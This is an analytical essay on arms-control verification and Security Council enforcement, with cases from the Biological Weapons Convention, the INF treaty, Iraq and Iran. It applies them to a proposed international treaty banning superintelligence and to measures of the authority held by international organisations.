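In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would add declarations, visits and investigations, with a new organisation to run them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would not reliably detect cheating, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. They also said inspectors would endanger the secrets of the country's biological defence programme and drug companies. Supporters thought imperfect inspections would be better than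 none.

Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the agreed parts bind nobody unless the whole text passes by consensus. On compliance, the draft would only create another group to discuss verification, and delegations were still arguing about whether that group's results could be legally binding. The United States questioned that wording, while Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions.

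The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than fifty years. The working group on strengthening it is due to hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the Convention's 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Germ weapons nevertheless did not spread as widely as many feared, and CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit. The Convention may well deserve some, but germs are also hard to control on a battlefield, and several major powers already had nuclear weapons. The ban probably worked best on governments that had little desire for germ weapons anyway.

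### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Washington's two objections in 2001 were that inspections would often miss cheating and would reveal too much about countries that complied. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector looking for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack the base. Weak monitoring lets the other side cheat, but strong monitoring may give the inspecting side such an advantage that it prefers to attack or build up its own forces.

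Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating does not pay if:

(*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if its cheating is detected. *G* is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

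Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, and monitoring must detect at least 44 per cent of unsuccessful attempts to deter it. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 76 per cent. Closer monitoring is therefore needed when cheating can succeed faster.

Sometimes satellites and spies alone can meet this requirement. If they can't, the watched state has to let inspectors in, and the model also requires that the inspectors not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible only if the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state is still safe for the state being inspected.

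Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods, including the years of inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and conscripts could quickly become soldiers. France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted them, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

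The United States and the Soviet Union both changed their positions on inspections during the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile facilities. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants either. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed permanent monitoring at just one factory, with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The final treaty left some places where a government might hide violations, but both sides found it acceptable.

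These cases fit the theory well, but they can't fully prove it. Leaders who don't want an agreement can say that inspections would expose secrets, and historians may struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before verification becomes the problem. Vaynman's later work also gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

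Russia's suspension of New START supports both explanations. Moscow said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, a condition unrelated to counting warheads. But President Putin also complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Russia had considered inspections safe for years, but they looked dangerous once it was at war.

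### What mutual inspection could do for AI

A large AI data centre, like a warship, is hard to hide and takes a long time to build, but the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a forbidden model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Satellites can find the data centre, but a government that wants to know what the chips are doing needs access to the building or trustworthy equipment inside it.

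Under mutual inspection, a rival's officials would get that access. American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors might steal their models, and the Chinese army would have similar worries about American inspectors. On-chip checks might one day ease both worries, and the INF factory sensor is an encouraging precedent for them.

Alternatively, a neutral inspectorate could see everything in each state and tell the other only whether it was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the conflict between openness and security, but only if both sides trust the inspectors to report violations and keep other secrets. Governments have reason to doubt that a neutral body will stay neutral, since the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. Two powers that reject a central inspector must either admit each other's inspectors or limit only what they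 can see from outside.

A ban on superintelligence would also need stricter checks than New START did. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons matter less when a state already has many. A few extra Russian warheads changed little, but supporters of a ban believe that a single superintelligence could be fatal. A ban can set its limits well below the dangerous level so that small violations are harmless, but better algorithms would keep shrinking that margin.

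Even if two powers could perfectly verify each other's compliance, other countries would have no right to see the results and no say in the limits. The limits would not bind those countries either, so one of them could keep working towards superintelligence. The two powers could then threaten that country, buy its cooperation or abandon their own restraint, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty.

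More countries could join in the inspections. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine shared the INF inspections in the United States after the Soviet Union broke up, and all four also had the right to inspect there under a later treaty, START. All but Russia gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited, so a country without the dangerous technology can still inspect one that has it.

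But mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as more countries join. If each of *n* countries inspects all the others, they need *n*(*n* − 1) sets of inspection rights. Two countries need two, ten need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. A shared inspectorate needs only one set for each country. This is a practical reason to create a central inspector, but that inspector would not need the power to make rules or punish anyone.

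Governments could model a ban on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Such a ban would barely reduce their practical autonomy, and it might deter countries that had no strong interest in superintelligence anyway. The temptation to cheat would be greater than with biological weapons, because advanced AI could bring both profits and military power. A company could hardly sell access to a banned model without revealing it, but a government could secretly keep one for its army.

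## When disarmament was forced: Iraq and Iran

A state that stays out of an arms treaty has no duties under it. But almost every state belongs to the United Nations, whose Security Council is the only international body that can lawfully order an unwilling state to disarm. It did this to Iraq in 1991 and to Iran from 2006. In both cases a few powerful states carried out most of the coercion, sometimes without the Council's permission.

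### What the Security Council can order

The Council's power to give orders comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, the Council's fifteen members must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the members have wide freedom to decide what counts as one. They can then order measures short of force, such as a trade embargo, or authorise military action if those measures would be inadequate. Under the Charter, every UN member state agrees to carry out these decisions. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, except when enforcing Chapter VII measures.

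A Security Council decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Its decisions bind even countries that voted against them or had no seat on the Council, so the other members of the UN have pooled a large part of their sovereignty. The permanent five have given up much less. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for Chapter VII. Each of the five can therefore veto action against itself, as the two founders can in the MIRI draft.

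The Council also has no army. The Charter's drafters expected governments to sign agreements to provide it with troops, but none ever did. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to fight, and those states keep command of their forces. Its military orders therefore take effect only when countries with strong armed forces want to enforce them.

### Iraq accepts the terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council imposed an embargo and then authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out, which an American-led coalition did early in 1991. The terms of the ceasefire are in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to:

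- declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, within 15 days
- give all of these up for destruction or removal
- admit inspectors to the sites it declared and to any others that the inspectors chose
- accept later monitoring, for which the resolution set no end date.

The resolution also made Iraq liable for war damage. The ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

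The Los Angeles Times (1991) described the terms as among the strictest measures of surrender in military history. Iraq accepted them three days later, while coalition troops still held part of its south. Its foreign minister called them "an unprecedented assault" on his country's sovereignty, according to an account on vLex, a legal database. Iraq consented only because it had lost a war that it had started.

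The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled everything else. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy documents and question officials. They had their own helicopters and could use an American U-2 spy plane. Inspectors under the chemical weapons ban have far less freedom, and must negotiate over the boundary of a suspected site.

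Iraq often resisted inspections. In September 1991 its forces surrounded a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found papers about a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1996 the Security Council demanded access again after Iraq kept inspectors out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, a collection of the Council's resolutions.

The inspections nevertheless worked. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq hid its germ weapons programme until 1995, when the inspectors' evidence and a senior defector forced it to admit more. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone.

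The veto made these measures hard to end. Only the Security Council could lift the export ban, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place even if every other member thought Iraq had complied. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with countries that would lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq then had much less reason to cooperate. A ban on superintelligence that only the United States and China could lift would have the same weakness.

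### Spying and the bombing of 1998

UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts and equipment from governments and relied on their intelligence agencies for tips. Some inspectors also listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out where guards were moving hidden material. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly to excuse its obstruction, but the report gave the accusation real support.

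The body that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires its technical body to share everything it learns with Washington and Beijing. This would make official a practice that caused a scandal in Iraq. Each founder would at least know that the other was receiving the information, but a third country would have the same worry that Iraq had.

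Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in October 1998. It backed down in November under the threat of air strikes, but a month later UNSCOM's head reported that Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors. They left, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days.

The Security Council had condemned Iraq's conduct but had not authorised the bombing. The United States and Britain argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the 1990 permission to use force, and that Iraq's violations revived it. Russia and China disagreed. The ceasefire resolution gives them some support, because its last paragraph leaves it to the Council to decide on "such further steps as may be required".

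Scher and colleagues list this bombing among the precedents for the MIRI draft's Protective Actions and write that Iraq's non-compliance eventually led to it. They do not mention that the bombing ended inspections for almost four years, during which governments had to guess what Iraq was doing.

### Inspectors return, and the United States invades

In November 2002, as American troops gathered in the region, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The American ambassador assured the others that the resolution contained no hidden trigger for war. Inspectors returned within weeks and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they did find that one type of missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began to destroy those missiles under their supervision.

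On 7 March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that he needed months, rather than weeks or years, to finish the main disarmament tasks. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution that would clear the way for war. They could not find nine votes, and France threatened a veto, so they withdrew the draft. The invasion began on 20 March. The United States and Britain again relied on the 1990 permission to justify the use of force. Most international lawyers rejected that argument, and in 2004 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the invasion illegal.

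American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. The inspectors had been more accurate than the governments that overruled them. But Iraq had readmitted them only because it feared an attack, so the threat of force helped to produce the evidence that the war was unnecessary.

The international powers over Iraq eventually ended, but they lasted long enough to give some support to critics who fear that such powers never end. The Security Council closed the inspection body in 2007 and lifted most of the remaining arms restrictions in 2010. Iraq finished paying compensation for the invasion of Kuwait in 2022, 31 years after it accepted the terms.

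### Laws for every country

The Council's orders to Iraq applied to one country that had attacked another. In April 2004 the Council used Chapter VII to give every state a permanent order. Resolution 1540 requires governments to pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard dangerous materials, and to control exports. Two months earlier a Pakistani scientist, A. Q. Khan, had admitted selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network, and existing treaties had few rules on such networks.

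No country outside the Council had a vote, and no parliament had to ratify the resolution. India and other states objected that fifteen governments were making law for the whole world. Pakistan, which had a seat that year, also questioned whether a body whose five permanent members keep nuclear weapons should make such laws, but it voted in favour. Some lawyers began to call the Council a world legislature.

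The critics were right about the principle, since a state could now have new lawmaking duties it had never accepted individually. In practice the resolution has been mild. Each government writes its own laws, and the committee that oversees the resolution collects reports and arranges help but can't punish anyone. The Council created the committee for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2032.

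The Council could issue a similar order on AI, requiring every state to prohibit large training runs. This would bind countries that refused to join a ban, without a new treaty or a new world authority. But all five permanent members would have to allow it, and each could then block its repeal. The order would also work worst against the United States and China, where it would matter most, because each could veto any penalty for breaking it.

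### Iran and the reversed veto

In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused. Russia and China both voted for the sanctions. Iran protested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a right to peaceful nuclear technology. But under the UN Charter, duties to the UN override other treaties, so the Council could forbid nuclear work that the treaty allowed.

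In 2015 Iran made an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the level needed for a bomb, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it for fifteen years. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspected site, a commission of eight (Iran, the other six countries and the EU) could decide the matter with five votes, exactly the number that the United States and the Europeans held together. The process could take no more than 24 days.

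The Security Council suspended its sanctions in return. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them, but they expected Russia or China to veto any new resolution. The negotiators solved this by turning the veto round:

1. Any participant could tell the Council that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions suspended.
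3. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned.

A veto normally protects an accused country from sanctions. Under this clause, usually called the "snapback", a veto would bring the sanctions back.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In 2020 the United States tried to use the clause, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, mostly arguing that the United States had already left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended received only four votes, and the sanctions returned in late September.

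Iran argued that the Europeans could not invoke the agreement because they had broken it first, by failing to deliver its economic benefits after the American withdrawal. Russia and China also reject the restored sanctions. The Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the 2015 resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council was finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The Europeans reply that they acted before the resolution expired, while Iran was far over the agreed limits.

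The sanctions were easier to restore than to apply. The sanctions committee cannot meet because the Council's members have not agreed on a chair. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions, though 11 members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The clause kept the two countries from blocking the return of the sanctions, but everyday enforcement still needs their cooperation.

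A ban on superintelligence could use the same device against its most powerful members. The MIRI draft lets either founder block a finding against itself. A treaty could instead let penalties begin unless both founders agreed to stop them. An accused founder could then not stop the penalties alone, but either founder could also punish the other on a false accusation, so both would hesitate to accept the rule.

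### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained traces of undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days after that. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

Israel said it was defending itself against a state that was close to having a nuclear bomb and had called for Israel's destruction. It could also point out that the two countries were already in conflict, since Iran had fired missiles at it in 2024. The United States told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Both countries had reason to worry about Iran's uranium. Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in bombs, according to the Hürriyet Daily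 News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran replied that it had no bomb, that the sites were under international inspection, and that the Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Council's approval. A few days into the war, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal. On the usual reading of the Charter, Iran has the stronger legal case, since Israel and the United States were mainly trying to prevent a future danger. The Israeli and American case depends on whether a state facing a nuclear threat must wait until an attack is imminent. The MIRI draft's case for striking countries outside the ban depends on the same question.

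### What happened to the inspections

Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA after the strikes. Inspectors later visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor in September 2026, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. They have lost track of the highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran has another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that the IAEA has never inspected. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location.

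The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons for the new war, including preventing an Iranian bomb and changing the regime. China's ambassador called the attack a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, according to Mint's *China Vetoes UN Security Council Draft Resolution On Strait Of Hormuz*. Iran struck back at American allies and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil.

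In March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states. It has not condemned the American and Israeli attacks, and can't while the United States has a veto. Bahrain then proposed that the Council authorise "all necessary means" to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Russia, China and France objected to authorising force, so Bahrain removed that wording. Russia and China still vetoed the weakened text on 7 April, as Newsmax's *Russia, China Veto UN Hormuz Resolution* (2026) reported. The vetoes denied the United States and its allies legal authorisation but did not stop the war.

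The nuclear dispute was still deadlocked in November 2026. In September, the IAEA's Board had voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Russia and China can block any action by the Council. IAEA chief Grossi calls access to the sites "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*).

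Iran says it can't safely admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb the same sites again. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also suggested that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran may be using these arguments to hide its uranium, but after what happened with UNSCOM, its worry about spying is reasonable.

The strikes did serious damage. In October Grossi told the Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But the inspectors now know much less about Iran's uranium than they did before the bombing. An attack on an illegal AI project could similarly destroy the data centre but leave nobody outside the country knowing whether copies of the model had survived.

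### Condemned in 1981, accepted in the MIRI draft

Israel had done something similar in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that it said Iraq would use to make bombs. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter" but imposed no sanctions on Israel. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, according to the Council's voting record. Iraq then began the larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war.

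Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, if a strike on an AI project met the draft's conditions, the parties would not regard it as aggression, and they would have to accept it unless both founders later agreed that it was unjustified.

A treaty cannot take away the rights that a country outside it has under the UN Charter. That country could still complain to the Security Council, but the United States and China have vetoes there too. If either had carried out or supported the strike, it could veto a resolution like the one that condemned Israel in 1981.

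Scher and colleagues cite UN sanctions, the inspections in Iraq, the bombing of 1998 and the strikes of 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. The Security Council's part in these and related cases varied widely:

| Action | Who did most of it | The Security Council's part |
|---|---|---|
| War to free Kuwait, 1991 | US-led coalition | Authorised it in advance |
| Disarmament of Iraq, from 1991 | UN and IAEA inspectors, under threat of American force | Ordered it |
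| Bombing of Iraq, 1998 | United States and Britain | No new authorisation |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | United States and Britain | No new authorisation |
| Sanctions on Iran, from 2006 | All states, on paper | Ordered them |
| Sanctions on Iran, restored 2025 | Mainly Western states | Restored under its 2015 clause, which Russia and China say has lapsed |
| Attacks on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States | No authorisation |

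A few strong states, above all the United States, had the power to coerce Iraq and Iran, and they used it whether or not the UN Security Council agreed. They would have that power with or without a ban on dangerous AI. But the Council's approval in 1991 gave inspectors rights that no government could have claimed alone, and the inspectors destroyed Iraq's weapons more thoroughly than bombing had. The Council's refusal to authorise the 2003 invasion had less effect, though it left the invaders without a clear legal mandate and with fewer allies.

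Article XII of the MIRI draft would remove much of the restraint that remains, because it grants permission before anyone has examined the evidence. Scher and colleagues want states to be able to act fast, which makes sense if a dangerous training run is nearly finished. But a large data centre takes months or years to build, so there would often be time for a vote. Negotiators could require a majority of a larger council to approve any non-emergency strike, with the attacking state excluded from the vote. The United States might attack without approval, as it did in 2003 when it could not find nine votes, but other countries would not have promised in advance to accept the attack.

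## What the cases and larger studies of treaties show about authority

The table answers the six questions about authority for the MIRI draft, the Baruch Plan and the regimes that governments have actually run.

| | Who decides | Who inspects, and can a state refuse? | Who enforces | How the basic rules change | How a state leaves | Have the powers grown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | United States and China, by consensus | Technical body and the two founders; either founder can block a challenge inspection | Any party, by force as a last resort | The two founders agree, and all parties are bound | 12 months' notice; larger chip clusters surrendered or disabled | Untested |
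| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No voting rule for the Authority; no veto over punishment | The Authority's staff; unclear for suspected secret sites | Unspecified | Left to negotiators | No procedure | Never created |
| Nuclear treaty and IAEA | 35-member Board, mostly by simple majority | IAEA; a state can keep inspectors out, but breaks its agreement | Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes | Amendments bind only states that ratify | 3 months' notice | Yes, partly with each state's consent |
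| Chemical weapons ban | All parties, or a 41-member Council, by two-thirds | OPCW; no right to refuse a challenge inspection | Members can suspend rights; the Security Council can do more | One negative vote defeats an amendment | 90 days' notice | Yes, by a majority vote in 2018 |
| US–Russian missile treaties | The two sides, by agreement | Each other; Russia stopped admitting inspectors | Each side, by responding in kind or leaving | Both sides agree | 3 or 6 months' notice | No; INF inspections ended on schedule |
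| Biological weapons ban | All parties, by consensus in practice | Nobody | Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes | Amendments bind only states that accept | 3 months' notice | No |
| Security Council orders | 15 members; nine votes needed and five vetoes | UN or IAEA inspectors; refusal risks sanctions or war | Willing states | New resolution | No procedure | Yes, to all states in 2004; the powers over Iraq ended |

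None of the working regimes has an army. When a state broke the rules and came under serious pressure, other states applied it.

Strong states have accepted majority voting in bodies with fairly weak powers, but have insisted on a veto where the powers are strong. Governments can be outvoted at the IAEA and the OPCW, which can inspect, condemn and suspend members. Five states kept a veto in the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise war. The missile treaties limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, and neither side could outvote the other. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan's demand that it give up its veto over punishment.

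The MIRI draft follows this pattern for its two founders, the United States and China. It is harsher on all other states than the Security Council is, because the two founders would be able to act without any other state's vote, whereas the Council's five permanent members need at least four other votes to act.

Where international bodies gained powers, governments, rather than inspectors, voted for the change. The IAEA's Board confirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared nuclear material, the OPCW's members gave its staff the job of identifying who carried out chemical attacks, and the Security Council expanded its own authority with Resolution 1540. This will not reassure a government that lost the vote, but it means critics should worry more about who controls a future council than about officials seeking more power.

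### Do the draft's precedents support it?

Scher and colleagues list precedents for most of their articles. They say a precedent shows that a plan can be put into effect, but not that it will work. Several of their examples fit well. The United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, a numerical limit like the one on training runs. The naval treaty of 1922 made great powers scrap warships they already had, so governments have accepted limits below what they could build.

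The precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for the Executive Council doesn't fit. They write that the Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no board. The Board belongs to the IAEA, a separate body, and its members can outvote the United States or China. A closer model is the joint commission of the INF Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow had to agree, but that commission applied rules only to those two countries.

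The draft treaty models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its Council must vote to allow an inspection, whereas the Convention's inspections go ahead unless its Council votes to stop them.

The amendment rule has even less support. According to the notes to Article XIV, revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the article itself requires only the agreement of the Council, which could mean two countries out of more than 190. The treaties the notes cite work differently. Parties have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, and they usually strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention through non-binding measures.

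The UN Charter and the IAEA's Statute are better precedents for binding a state that objects. An amendment to the Charter binds every member once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The Statute has a similar two-thirds rule, without vetoes, and lets a member leave if it rejects an amendment. But under both rules every member has a say in the change. None of the amendment clauses that Scher and colleagues cite lets two members rewrite the duties of all the others.

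The draft would let a country withdraw with twelve months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Its requirement that a departing country surrender or disable its chips has no such precedent, as its authors admit. The closest parallel in trade law may be American agreements on nuclear cooperation, which normally let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the buyer tests a bomb or ends IAEA safeguards. That right covers only what the United States supplied, while the draft would also cover chips a country had made for itself.

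Scher and colleagues also cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty. The Council has power over every UN member, so it could act whether or not North Korea still belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It chose measures short of force. The case therefore supports collective sanctions on a country that has left a treaty, but not a single state's decision to bomb that country.

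Scher and colleagues use the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as their example of a ban on something that did not yet threaten anyone. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer such lasers. As they point out, it does not try to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident, and the AI ban they propose would have to prevent both.

### How much authority international bodies usually have

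A handful of famous cases can mislead, so political scientists have measured authority across many organisations. In the largest such project, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues scored the authority of 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010 (*From Scoring to Aggregation*, 2017). They looked at how each one admits and suspends members, changes its constitution, sets its budget, deals with members that don't pay, and makes policy.

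Each organisation gets two scores between 0 and 1. Its delegation score rises when people who take no orders from governments, such as secretariat staff or judges, can propose decisions, make them or settle disputes. For pooling, a body scores 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 if all must agree, 0.66 if a large majority can decide and 1 if a simple majority can. The researchers then reduce the score if the decisions don't fully bind members or need ratification:

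*pooling = voting score × weight for binding force × weight for ratification*

Suppose an organisation adopts binding rules (weighted 1) by a two-thirds vote (0.66), but each rule applies only to countries that ratify it (0.5). The result is 0.66 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.33, the same as for a body where every member has a veto and decisions bind at once. A state gives up little authority by accepting majority votes if it can decline to ratify the rules they produce.

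International organisations gained authority, mostly after the Cold War. Among the 51 that existed from 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Hooghe and colleagues compare the rise in pooling to replacing consensus with a large-majority vote in two of the six areas. States gave up the least authority over suspending members and changing the organisations' constitutions, where sovereignty is most at stake, but secretariats gained power to start proceedings against members that broke the rules.

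Delegation changed in 49 of the 76 organisations and increased in 44 of those, which critics who expect powers to grow can cite. But organisations with a lot of delegation did not change more than others, so Hooghe and colleagues conclude that delegation does not seem to lead to more delegation. Pooling rose in 37 organisations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. Most organisations with high pooling started with it. A country worried about a ban's future powers should therefore focus somewhat more on the founding text than on the chance that those powers will grow later.

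Delegation and pooling are only weakly correlated (0.14 in 2010). The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, pools a great deal and delegates very little. The West African community ECOWAS has a strong secretariat and court, but its members keep a veto over nearly everything. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) explains delegation as a way to cope with many members and a wide remit, and pooling as a decision about whether to keep the national veto. Negotiators could therefore give a ban a capable inspectorate without majority voting, or the reverse.

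#### A second measure

*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) measures how far international organisations can constrain what states do, rather than how the organisations run their own affairs. It covers 34 organisations, sampled from 174 to represent different regions and subjects, and is based on more than 1,000 legal documents from 1919 to 2013. It scores each organisation on seven functions: setting the agenda, making rules, monitoring, interpreting rules, enforcing them, producing knowledge and evaluating its own work.

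For each function they combine autonomy, which is how little control any one state has over decisions, with bindingness, which is how much those decisions limit states:

*authority = √(autonomy × bindingness)*

An international body needs both autonomy and the power to bind its members, and if it scores zero on either, it has no authority. The UN's panel of climate scientists has a lot of autonomy, but its recommendations aren't binding. NATO has little autonomy because every member must agree to its decisions, though those decisions are firmly binding once made.

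The average organisation scored 0.27 out of 1 in 2010. The European Union scored highest at 0.70. The UN came second at 0.62, largely because the Security Council can issue binding orders. States gave up the most authority over agendas, where the average across all organisations and years was 0.45. Monitoring averaged 0.14 and enforcement 0.17, and only the evaluation of an organisation's own work scored lower, at 0.02. A ban on superintelligence would depend heavily on monitoring and enforcement, which states have been reluctant to hand over.

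Authority grew on this measure too, but the published graph adds up every organisation's score, so the total rises whenever a new one is founded. Differences between organisations were about three times as large as changes within them over time, which again suggests that the original design matters more than later growth.

The MIRI draft's Council would score differently under the two projects' methods. Hooghe and colleagues would give its voting rule 0.33, the same score as a conference where all parties must agree. Zürn and colleagues rank decision-making bodies from 1 to 9, with higher ranks for bodies that leave individual members less control. A small council that decides unanimously gets a 4, while an assembly of all members that decides by simple majority gets a 3. The second method better reflects the position of the many countries that would have no vote.

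Security organisations rank near the bottom in both projects. NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation are all in the lowest quarter of the 2010 scores. Zürn and colleagues take this as a sign that states guard their independence most closely on security. Of the 33 organisations that appear in both projects, NATO comes 28th for delegation and 32nd for pooling.

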